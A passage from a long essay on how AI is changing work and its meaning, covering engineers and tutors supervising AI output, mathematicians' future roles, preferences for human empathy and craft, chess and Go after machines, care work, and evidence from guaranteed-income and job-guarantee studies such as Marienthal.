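
The engineers had thought of themselves as people who write code, but one said he was now "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Testers had always checked other people's work for a living. One test engineer said she liked working with AI because it found gaps in her tests, and she thought her role should be to make the tests better. Alami and colleagues conclude that the harm depends less on how much people use AI than on whether it takes over the work that uses their expertise.

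If that is right, people who chose a job because they like making things see supervisory work as a poor replacement, though the work isn't meaningless in itself. People who enter the profession later may choose it because they like judging and organising, and they might be content with it.

Three testers are far too few to establish this, and the counts for engineers may exaggerate the problems, because the interviewers asked directly about concerns and responsibility for AI-written code, and one mention was enough to count. The company also graded its staff on a five-level AI "maturity" ladder, which some found threatening. The engineers might have stayed more satisfied if the company had introduced AI more gently.

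### Taking part or watching

Directing an AI agent and monitoring one can be very different jobs. In an early scenario study, Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) found that people considered work more meaningful when they took part in decisions than when they monitored AI. Because the scenarios were imagined, the study can't show how people feel after three months of monitoring, but a small field study offers some evidence.

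In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They had enough autonomy, and the workload was mostly tolerable, but they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and fellow tutors, and not knowing whether their feedback made any difference.

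The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, and a way to share conversations with each other. The filter made the task more interesting and sharing gave the tutors a sense of community, but neither helped with their uncertainty about their impact. That uncertainty was reasonable, because the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The lecturer could have fixed this by acting on the feedback and telling the tutors what had changed, but no screen design could have.

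The study covered only one course with eight tutors, who also had classes to teach. Someone who reads logs all day would probably find the work harder to bear. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that people will like supervising AI as long as they control how they do it.

*Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study from MIT, covers more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies introduced generative AI, they increasingly asked professional and technical staff to oversee a process instead of carrying it out. Engineers have called this supervisory control for decades. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank used the term for people directing underwater machines that acted on their own between instructions.

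Jobs overseeing automated systems vary greatly. People who run nuclear power stations or fly airliners have interesting, well-paid but stressful work. Machine operators in factories also oversee automated equipment, but they often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. *Humans in the Loop* finds a similar range in work with generative AI, from tedious review of its output to skilled troubleshooting. It recommends software that makes clear what the AI is doing, jobs that let people learn and move up, and training in judgement.

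That advice is sensible, but the comparison with pilots may be too hopeful. Airlines and power companies pay for skilled, alert supervisors because a mistake can kill hundreds of people. A retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions has no such reason, so it can hire someone cheaply to skim them or let a few bad ones through.

Some of the companies also used AI to predict what their own experts would say, so that a worker who needed input from several departments wouldn't have to consult each one. This speeds up the work but removes conversations that might have made a supervisory job less lonely.

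### Why people watch reliable machines badly

People are bad at the job of monitoring machines, even with good pay and good software, and the reasons grow stronger as the machine improves. Researchers knew about this problem long before generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the job as "very boring but very responsible".

The engineer at the travel company might review 20 changes a day. If one change in 20 has a serious fault, she finds about one a day, which gives her good reason to read carefully. If the agents improve until one change in 2,000 has a serious fault, she will see one about every five months. By then she will have read nearly 2,000 changes in a row without a serious fault, and it would take unusual discipline to read the next one as if it might have one.

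When something goes wrong, an engineer also has more to work out if an agent wrote the code. Vella and Blincoe's review of this research describes Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris's finding that people were slower to take over from an automated decision aid that failed. Endsley and Kiris thought this was because people had gone from working on the problem to watching it. If an agent wrote the refund code, the engineer has to work out, while customers are complaining, why it rounds down, which she would remember if she had written it herself.

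Her skill may fade too. Bainbridge's central irony was that the better a system works, the less practice people get at handling its failures. The remaining failures are also likely to be hard, since the designers have already dealt with the easier ones.

Vella and Blincoe think that supervising generative AI may avoid some of this, because the engineer steers it from one prompt to the next instead of passively monitoring it. That description fits the tools people used in early 2025 better than it fits an agent that works alone for hours and returns changes to thirty files. In late summer 2026, 69 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

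*On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (Newport) describes a senior engineer who was delighted when AI cut a week's task to two days. Then features he had generated with AI crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He went back to writing most of his code by hand because he thought it was the only way to understand it properly. This is one engineer's experience, and better agents will make fewer such mistakes, but by Bainbridge's argument they will also make him less likely to notice those that remain.

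Regular practice can help people keep their skills. An engineer at the Danish company began each day with some coding by hand, and half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Airlines also have pilots practise in simulators. However, practice takes paid time, and its benefit is hard to see until something fails.

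### Mathematicians who explain instead of prove

People can also take on roles other than checking AI's work. On 5 October 2026, in *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) proposed that their profession stop competing with machines to produce theorems. They want it to replace its "ownership culture", in which people earn their standing by publishing results first, with one based on understanding, judgement and communication.

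Mathematicians would explore the many new results AI produces, work out what they mean and explain them to others. They would also repair errors in the existing literature and find new ways to write mathematics. Universities would hire people for their talks, discussions and mentoring as well as their papers. In research labs, groups would think together and use AI carefully, checking its output.

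Understanding and explaining AI-generated proofs is a much more attractive job than approving code. It involves more contact with people than proving theorems alone in an office, and understanding a hard proof is an achievement even if a machine found it. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagines mathematicians choosing from a great many AI-generated results and writing books about them. He would give more credit to those who explain machine results than to those who generate them.

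But directing and checking AI agents leaves out what drew many people to mathematics. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026) lists "the joy of having an idea that solves it" among the things mathematicians have handed over. More than half of the young mathematicians surveyed that autumn said they would not want a career explaining computers' proofs.

Tastes can change, though perhaps not in time for them. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that mathematicians haven't always prized proving theorems most. In sixteenth-century Italy, they won jobs in equation-solving duels. But scientists have valued a community of their peers since Archimedes, on this account. If so, students who have never known mathematics without AI may find explanation as satisfying as their teachers found proof. Testers at the Danish company similarly minded AI less than engineers did.

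A more serious difficulty is that AI can also explain mathematics. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that mathematicians already find chatbots sometimes explain papers better than the people who wrote them, and says AI may eventually explain far better than any human. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, considers AI better than the best mathematicians at both proving and checking results.

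Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too, but argue that mathematics exists partly to expand human understanding and that its cultural role needs humans. This is a good argument for people doing mathematics, because a machine can't understand something for them. It is a weaker argument for paying them to do it, since a person can study a proof for her own sake in the evenings, with AI as her teacher.

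Etingof and Gerovitch give more ordinary reasons why mathematicians will still be paid. Students will still want human teachers, some donors have given money that universities can spend only on mathematics, and universities change slowly. These conditions protect people who already have permanent posts better than they protect a student looking for one.

### How beginners would learn to judge

All supervisory work calls for judgement, and beginners face the same problem as the trainee copywriter, because AI now does the work through which they would develop it. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that judgement requires technical proficiency and is not a managerial ability to direct people or machines. A student who can get a sophisticated argument out of an AI hasn't shown that she has that proficiency.

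Some mid-career developers interviewed for *The AI-native developer* also wondered whether they were getting better at software engineering or "just better at prompting". In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who had left the judgement to AI described their work as empty. The researchers think these students lacked autonomy and competence, but the evidence comes from group discussions, not an established test of motivation.

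Etingof and Gerovitch's ideas about hiring and training offer a partial answer. If examiners question a student in person, she has to understand the proof, and it matters less who wrote it. The travel company could likewise have a junior engineer explain an agent's code to a colleague before it goes live. The engineer would learn something, and both would have someone to talk to.

Training someone to judge an AI agent's work would take up both the trainee's time and a trainer's, and the company might never benefit. Once the trainee has learned, a competitor can hire him without having paid to train him. Each company would therefore prefer that another did the training. Professions have dealt with this problem through apprenticeships and licences, but those took a long time to set up, and a company that expects AI to do the judging in five years has little reason to start.

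### How many supervisors, and for how long

A simple calculation gives the number of people needed for checking:

People needed = pieces of work × share that someone checks × hours per check ÷ hours each person works

If the travel company's agents produce 400 changes a week and each takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes 200 hours, or five engineers working 40 hours each. If people check only the riskiest tenth, the company needs half of one engineer's time. It would need five engineers again if the agents produced ten times as many changes. Checking can therefore support many jobs, but only while the volume of work grows at least as fast as the share that people check falls.

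AI that checks AI will reduce that share. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer catches 19 of them without rejecting any good ones. The engineer would have to read the other 981 to look for the last fault, which would take about twelve weeks, and she might still miss it. The company will skip that review if the fault would only give a few customers the wrong refund, but the review is easily worth twelve weeks if the software controls a radiotherapy machine.

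So human checking should last longest where mistakes have serious consequences and people still catch some that AI misses. The law may also keep people checking AI's work. Faas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act may require human oversight when AI helps to grade students. But a legal requirement can create a job without giving the person in it anything useful to do. Engineering Enablement describes a possible future in which developers approve code on an industrial scale, earn rewards for the number of approvals and take the blame when something fails. These developers would be hard to replace, mainly because the company needs someone to hold responsible.

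People may well still set goals for AI agents after they no longer need to check the agents' work. AI might predict better than anyone at the travel company how customers will react to losing their discount, but the owners still have to decide whether they care more about those customers or about this year's profit. They don't need five engineers to make that decision, and one decision about refunds can guide any number of agents.

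## Jobs in which people want a human

If the copywriter's agency no longer needs her, she could look for work that customers want a person to do. She might retrain as a counsellor, because clients value the relationship as well as the advice. She might make pottery, because some buyers like knowing that a person made the bowl. If she had the talent, she could play chess for a living, because spectators want to watch people compete. AI can already write comforting messages, design attractive objects and beat any chess player, so these jobs depend on customers caring about more than the result.

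### Comfort from a person or from AI

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between empathy from a human and empathy from an AI. In three of their four experiments, participants imagined a situation, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and received replies to them. The labels were always accurate.

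| Who wrote the human replies | Participants | Chose the human | How much higher people rated AI's replies (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| Research assistants | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| Selected writers, including crisis responders | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
| Online strangers, replying about real events | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

People mostly chose the human but then rated AI higher. Their preference for a human was modest, even though they gave up nothing by choosing one, and a 58 to 42 split would leave AI with a large share of the market. AI's lead in the ratings was much smaller when the human replies came from selected writers. This is encouraging for trained carers, although that experiment also used different situations and different AI replies.

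People prefer a human in some jobs partly because they believe that a person cares. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, from European Friends of the Hebrew University, describes nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, in which AI wrote every reply. Participants found the same reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written it. According to Harvard D3, this belief mattered for replies that expressed care or shared feelings, but made almost no difference for replies that only showed an understanding of the situation. So a nurse who explains a test result may be easier to replace than one who sits with the patient afterwards.

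*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) found that participants rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic when they suspected that AI had helped with it. A counsellor or other carer who has AI draft messages could therefore lose the advantage of being human.

People who are not in distress may care less about whether a reply comes from a human. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people judge replies to somebody else's experience. The participants preferred AI's replies to those of crisis responders, and knowing who had written the replies did not reverse the preference.

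Patients may want a human doctor even when an AI would be more accurate. Surgical patients in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* preferred a doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate AI with no doctor present. The question was hypothetical, however, and it is easier to accept less accurate information when nothing depends on it.

There is also some evidence from Starbucks. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes how the company automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with getting customers to stay longer. Only the notes clearly need a barista, so it's hard to tell how much the extra staff contributed.

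### Whether the preference survives experience with AI

The preference for a human could fade as people get used to confiding in AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with AI or a human stranger. Between 63 and 76 percent chose AI, the opposite of what Wenger and colleagues found. Perhaps people worry more that a stranger will judge them in a live conversation than in a single written reply.

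In two of the experiments, the researchers then ignored these choices and randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a human. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. This effect also appeared among participants who had originally asked for a human.

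A longer study with OpenAI followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a person. They could say yes to both.

| What they discussed each day | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
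| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The people who discussed non-personal topics also used ChatGPT every day, but their preferences hardly changed. Confiding in AI, rather than just using it, seems to change people's minds. Nearly three quarters of those who discussed personal topics for a month would still choose a person.

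The study recorded whom people said they would turn to, not whom they turned to. It analysed fewer than 40 percent of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Those who disliked talking to a chatbot were probably more likely to drop out, so the shift towards AI could be smaller in the general population.

A counsellor could lose work even if all her clients still want her. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, 52.4 percent of 82 Australian adults said they would ideally use both AI and professionals, 26.8 percent wanted only professionals and 19.5 percent only AI. A client who used to see her counsellor every week might talk to AI most evenings and come once a month, which would cut their sessions together by about three quarters. AI might also bring in people who would never have considered counselling, so the total amount of counselling work could rise or fall.

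Teachers face similar competition from AI tutors, which can explain fractions at any hour and as many times as a pupil likes. But pupils can get explanations without learning much, as the experiments on unrestricted AI help showed. A good teacher notices when a pupil has stopped trying and gets her to continue. Young children also need an adult to look after them during the day. Private tutors who mostly explain homework are therefore in a weaker position than primary school teachers.

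### What people pay for human-made things

People say they value human work. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent said they would pay more for creative work by a person than by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less, and found it less beautiful, when they believed a machine had made it.

The preference for human work is harder to find when real money is involved. In Abel and Johnson's short-story experiment, readers who believed ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than the others did, but the two groups' average offers for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents, out of a possible 50. About 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for a human story, but even among them the authorship label had no clear effect on payment.

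In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed some of the games by instructing an AI coding agent, and AI designed others by itself. Consumers then offered real money to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version.

In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also fetched less than AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. AI's advantage was almost the same whether or not consumers were told who had designed a game (6.0 cents if told, 6.8 cents if not). Both groups of designers had expected their games to beat AI's.

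However, AI also wrote the code for the human designers' games, so a "human" game was one in which a person had supplied the ideas. People also don't expect to treasure a game they play for a minute, so the result is more relevant to apps and advertisements than to paintings.

Buyers may care more about whether a person made a physical object when it is one of a kind. Imas reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to the value of an AI-generated one. Buyers seem to assume that AI could always make another.

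Some of the value people place on human work may come from comparing it with AI work. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued art labelled as human-made more highly only when they saw it next to art labelled as AI-generated. A potter might therefore do better in a shop that also sells machine-made bowls, as long as the shop labels them honestly.

AI songs get only 1 to 3 percent of music streams, which *Dream machine* (2026) treats as evidence that listeners will pay for authenticity. But the essay compares AI songs with those of named artists, who have fans and publicity, and most songs by unknown people also get few streams.

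On this evidence, a painter with a small following has better prospects than a copywriter whose readers don't know or care who wrote the ad. The market for games also suggests that AI can make a job people like less rewarding. Nearly nine in ten designers had at least moderately enjoyed the work. After watching AI design a game, they made better games but took slightly less pride in them (0.14 standard deviations, a borderline result), though their enjoyment did not fall significantly. This fits Gans's idea that people lose something when they learn that a machine could do their work.

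### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go players have known longer than almost anyone that machines can outperform them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the program's most famous move, the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and Lee said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

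Strong computers clearly haven't driven everyone away from chess. Windows on Theory calls the game "actually thriving", and the website Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. Many of those accounts must be inactive, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and a popular television series, so the membership figure doesn't show that strong computers attract people to chess.

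Although people have opened a hundred million online chess accounts, the world title has not become more lucrative. The 1990 championship match had a prize fund of $3 million, worth about $7 million in 2024, when the fund was $2.5 million. This comparison is crude because the 1990 match was between two exceptionally famous rivals, and players can now also earn money from streaming and online lessons.

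The quality of play improved, at least in Go. Researchers can measure this by using a strong program to estimate how much each move helps or hurts the player's chances. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professionals did not improve after merely seeing AlphaGo's moves, but did once free programs let them examine the reasoning behind a move. A comparison with professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs supported this explanation.

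*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that Go players' moves became better and more original after AI surpassed the best players. The improvement was still sharp when the researchers left out every move that matched the program's choice, so players did more than memorise. This is a hopeful result for competence, because the players studied with AI but had to play without it.

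Lee Sedol told an audience in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between the best Go players and the rest, because the best make better use of it, according to the Korean newspaper 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). In office work, by contrast, AI has often helped weaker workers most, perhaps because office workers can use AI while they perform a task and Go players can't.

Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, has become so strong that Lee compares the gap between them to that between heaven and earth (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that Shin beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in July 2026. Professionals often start with extra stones on the board in such matches, so a win doesn't necessarily mean that people have caught up.

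Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there would be an opponent he could not beat. He was 36, an age when most Go professionals are past their best, so AI was probably not the only reason. But in 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, he still describes himself as someone who lost his job to AI, and he tells people not to panic.

The existence of AlphaGo was enough to take away Lee's chance to be the best at something, though he kept his autonomy and skill. No tournament had replaced him with a program, and he could have kept playing for money in front of people who admired him. Thousands of other professionals kept playing, perhaps because most of them had never expected to be the best and had always known somebody who could beat them.

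### Why chess is a poor model for most jobs

Chess and Go survived stronger computers for the same reason that sprinting survived faster machines, because people pay to watch other people compete. Few people would watch a computer defend a position that a nervous 18-year-old might lose, because the computer would easily hold it.

A hospital that orders a translated leaflet gains nothing from the translator's struggle, and most jobs resemble hers more than the chess player's.

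Chess also has rules against using machines. Those rules need enforcement, and there were many cheating incidents in chess and Go in 2020, when competition moved online. But players, organisers and spectators all want the rules to work. A copywriter who refuses to use AI has no such protection, because her clients can go to an agency that uses it.

The biggest problem is that chess has few paid positions. Millions of people can follow the same final, so a few famous players attract most of the audience and the sponsorship. Nearly everyone else plays for nothing or pays an entry fee. Chess is therefore good evidence that people will still enjoy difficult activities after AI surpasses them, but not that anyone will pay them a salary for it.

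Live music and theatre employ more people, since a town can support its own band, but recordings have competed with them for a century. Teaching an activity may offer steadier work than performing it. A chess coach can earn a living teaching thirty children who will never win a tournament, and the parents may want an adult who knows their child.

### Meaning, pay and control in care work

There are far more jobs in care than in chess or pottery. A care assistant who helps an old man wash and eat can see that she is useful, which gives her a strong sense of what Martela and Riekki call beneficence. She also uses skills that are easy to underestimate, such as noticing that he is more confused than last week or persuading him to drink.

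A home care worker's autonomy depends on her employer. Suppose an agency sends her to twelve people a day, and its software sets the order of the visits and allows twenty minutes for each. If one client wants to talk about his late wife, she has to interrupt him or arrive late at the next house.

She might rate this job 5 for skill variety, 5 for task identity, 7 for task significance, 2 for autonomy and 5 for feedback. Hackman and Oldham's formula gives it a score of 57, lower than the 73 for the copywriter's job of editing AI drafts. The plain sum of the ratings, which predicted motivation slightly better in their data, reverses the ranking, with 24 for the care assistant and 20 for the copywriter. If the agency let the care assistant plan her own visits and her autonomy rose to 6, the formula would give 170, the same as for the copywriter's job before AI.

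A worker in one of these jobs may not feel connected to others, even though she meets people all day. She may rarely see a colleague, and the European survey measured relatedness by support from colleagues and managers. Some clients will be rude or won't remember her. She also has to appear patient when she isn't, which can be exhausting.

Low pay is the clearest disadvantage. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the typical home health or personal care aide earned about $34,900 a year in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers. A shortage of carers could raise wages, but if thousands of former office workers apply for the same jobs, employers will have little reason to pay more. Governments pay for much of this care, so wages depend on public budgets as well as on how much families value a kind carer.

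Not everyone would be good at these jobs, either. Imas answers the objection that most people aren't artists by arguing that workers only need to make a product feel as if someone made it for the customer. That may be true of baristas and tailors, but a programmer who chose his job because he likes working alone in silence may make a poor nursery teacher.

Craft has nearly the opposite profile. A potter controls her day and can see her skill improve, but she may work alone and sell nothing for a month. Athletes are highly competent and often belong to close teams, but most have to stop young. Teaching perhaps balances the needs best, if schools leave teachers some freedom over how they teach.

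### How many people these jobs could employ

Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. He counts nearly 50 million Americans working in areas such as education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services, a little under a third of the country's roughly 160 million workers. That total must include many workers customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks and hotel laundry workers. If customers want a human in only half of these jobs, the sector is much smaller and more people are exposed to AI.

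The table shows how much the sector would have to grow to employ everyone who lost a job elsewhere if no other new jobs appeared.

| Share of other jobs lost | Growth needed if all 50 million count | Growth needed if 25 million count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 54% |
| 25% | 55% | 135% |
| 50% | 110% | 270% |

The figures in the top row seem achievable. Schools that cut their classes from 24 pupils to 16 would need 50 percent more teachers, and an ageing population will need more carers in any case. The bottom row would require transforming the economy. One precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, but that change took generations.

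Like Thompson and colleagues, Imas expects spending to shift towards personal services as people get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. If AI makes manufactured goods and software very cheap, ordinary households might spend the way rich ones do now.

A comment below the essay, apparently by the economist Philip Trammell, challenges this prediction. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet performers still receive almost none of its spending because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI will probably speed up such inventions, so comparing rich and poor households today may be a bad way to predict what everyone will want later. This objection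 is strong for singers and potters but weaker for teachers and nurses, who make up a far larger share of the workforce than a century ago.

The forecast also depends on who has money. A family may want a private tutor, a weekly cleaner and a carer for a grandparent, but it can't pay them if both parents have lost their jobs to AI. The only customers would then be people who still had an income and governments that paid for everyone else.

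## Guaranteed income and guaranteed jobs

A guaranteed income, meaning regular payments that do not depend on working, would let that family keep its tutor and its carer after both parents lost their jobs. It might not be enough for the parents if their jobs gave them much besides pay. In that case, a government might prefer a job guarantee, a public promise of paid work to anyone in a defined group who wants it.

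### What people lose besides pay

The best-known study of this question comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single factory. The factory closed at the start of the Great Depression, and by 1932 three-quarters of the village's families had nobody in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the villagers and published their findings in 1933. People had more free time but did less with it. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) recounts that they borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Unemployed men walked more slowly in the street.

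Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides a wage. It structures their time, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active.

Much of this list overlaps with relatedness and beneficence, but time structure is different and even conflicts with autonomy, because an employer sets the hours. A copywriter who resents her nine o'clock meeting may find, six months after losing her job, that she is still not dressed at noon. Even a dull job can provide most of what Jahoda lists, which would explain why people in Marienthal missed the factory. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman there as saying that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

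But the villagers had also become very poor, and people who are hungry and worried about the rent may well walk slowly and stop going to concerts. Marienthal can't show how they would have felt if they had kept receiving their wages.

### What workers say they would accept

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and classified workers by what mainly attached them to their jobs.

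| Main reason for valuing the job | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| The work itself (purpose, learning or contributing to society) | 33% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Belonging and company | 23% |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% |

The workers surveyed then considered a hypothetical guaranteed income for leaving their jobs. Most would leave for their full current salary, but 20 percent would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. This share was similar among people with low (21 percent), middle (18 percent) and high incomes (22 percent).

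People's reasons for valuing their jobs made only a small difference to their price for leaving. The median was 80 percent of salary among those who valued the work itself and 70 percent among those who worked for the pay. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and country, the average gap was about two percentage points, or five to six when the calculation included people who refused every offer. Many people who say they value their work for its own sake would therefore take a pay cut to stop doing it. These two answers can be consistent, since a teacher can love teaching and still be exhausted by forty hours of it a week.

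These answers were hypothetical. A nurse who says yes after a bad shift might miss the ward a few months later, and another might say no because she doesn't trust any government to keep paying. Someone who takes the money and leaves her job might look for one she likes better rather than give up work. Respondents also presumably imagined leaving while everyone else kept working, but AI could take their friends' jobs too, whether or not any of them wanted to leave.

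If people judge themselves accurately, replacing their full salaries would leave most of them better off and at least a fifth worse off. But few governments could afford that. A payment of $1,000 a month, a common amount in trials, would replace about a quarter of the typical American worker's pay. On that amount, most people who lost their jobs would be seriously short of money, regardless of what else they lost with the job.

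### Equal money with and without work

Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effects of work from those of money better than a survey can. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees living in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees cannot legally hold formal jobs. The researchers randomly assigned blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks.

People in the work group earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. About three days a week, they walked through their block four times and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The cash group received the same amount just for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka for the survey. The 450 taka was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume.

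The researchers combined seven measures of well-being, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 points compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where people can't raise their scores just to please an interviewer. Life satisfaction was the only one of the seven measures that clearly rose in the cash group too, so measuring satisfaction alone would have missed most of the benefit of working.

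At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work. Between 66 and 70 percent (the paper's figures vary) were willing to do it without pay. More than half chose to work unpaid even when the alternative was a short survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings.

Jahoda's list explains only some of this. Some workers, chosen at random, received a calendar of their working days, but the added structure made no difference. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash group, and the increase came on their days off. People who had been more idle before the experiment didn't gain more from working. The work and cash groups reported spending their time similarly, probably because the job took a few minutes from each of many activities.

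The clearest change was in how valuable people thought they were to their families. Among men, this rose with work but fell with cash alone, while among women it rose with both. Hussam and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because men in this community are the traditional breadwinners. This explanation is tentative because the researchers could not vary each feature of the job separately. If it is right, a guaranteed income could be worse for men than for women wherever people still expect men to earn the family's living.

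A camp where hardly anyone has a job resembles a society without work more closely than any European town does, and work still helped. This is evidence against the idea that people will stop missing jobs once their neighbours don't have them either. But these refugees had fled mass killings about two years earlier, most of them had symptoms of depression, and they could not move away or legally take a job. Only five of the roughly 200 adults in each block took part, so having a job also set them apart. A job that everybody can have may do less for a man's standing at home.

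The job was also pleasant by most standards, with seven and a half hours of work a week, no heavy labour and a kind employer. The experiment is good evidence that a little work can help people who have almost nothing to do, but not that forty hours a week would help them more.

### The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal, offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the pilot and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

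After about eight weeks of training, participants could take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or join a new social enterprise. They earned at least the minimum wage that unions and employers had agreed for their occupation, about €1,500 a month. People at the enterprise did carpentry and gardening, renovated furniture, helped elderly residents and planned a bike trail. They could propose their own projects, and staff adapted jobs to their health and family duties. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who received an offer after the training turned it down.

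The researchers matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, they used a questionnaire based on Jahoda's ideas to compare those who had started with those still waiting. The table shows how much higher the early starters scored on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benefit | Gain from starting early | Chance of a gain this large if the job had no effect |
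|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 19.9 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 13.8 | 3% |
| Activity | 11.1 | 6% |
| Social contact | 8.5 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 6.3 | 16% |
| Time structure | 5.0 | 17% |

The study's main result is a gain of 10.8 points on an index that combines Jahoda's five benefits with financial strain. Nearly a third of that gain comes from reduced financial strain, which is a benefit of having more money. Jahoda's five benefits alone rose by about nine points on average. Recognition rose the most and time structure the least, which fits the refugee experiment. But only 43 people answered these questions, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The early starters showed no clear improvement in depression or anxiety.

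These figures probably understate how much a job helped the people who got one. Being in the early group raised the share of days in employment by only about half, so the effect of working could be around twice as large. The benefits also lasted, with participants scoring 13 points higher on the index a year later than similar unemployed people in other towns, although only 30 percent of that comparison group answered the survey.

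The biggest problem is that the pilot changed people's income and work at the same time. Early starters had €392 a month more than those still waiting, an increase from €888 to €1,280. Some of them might have felt just as well with an extra €392 and no job. The pilot therefore shows that a guaranteed job is better than unemployment on ordinary benefits, but not that it is better than a generous guaranteed income.

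The scheme almost eliminated long-term unemployment, and there was no sign that guaranteed jobs pushed other residents out of work. Over the whole period, public spending came to €1,092 a month for each eligible person, compared with €850 for similar people elsewhere.

A job guarantee would be much harder to run if AI had taken most people's jobs. The town had a labour force of about 4,000, and the social enterprise employed 45 people. If a tenth of the workforce needed guaranteed jobs, the town would have to find work for 400 people, and it has a limited amount of work such as gardening. Ordinary employers, who took on many of the participants, would also have fewer vacancies.

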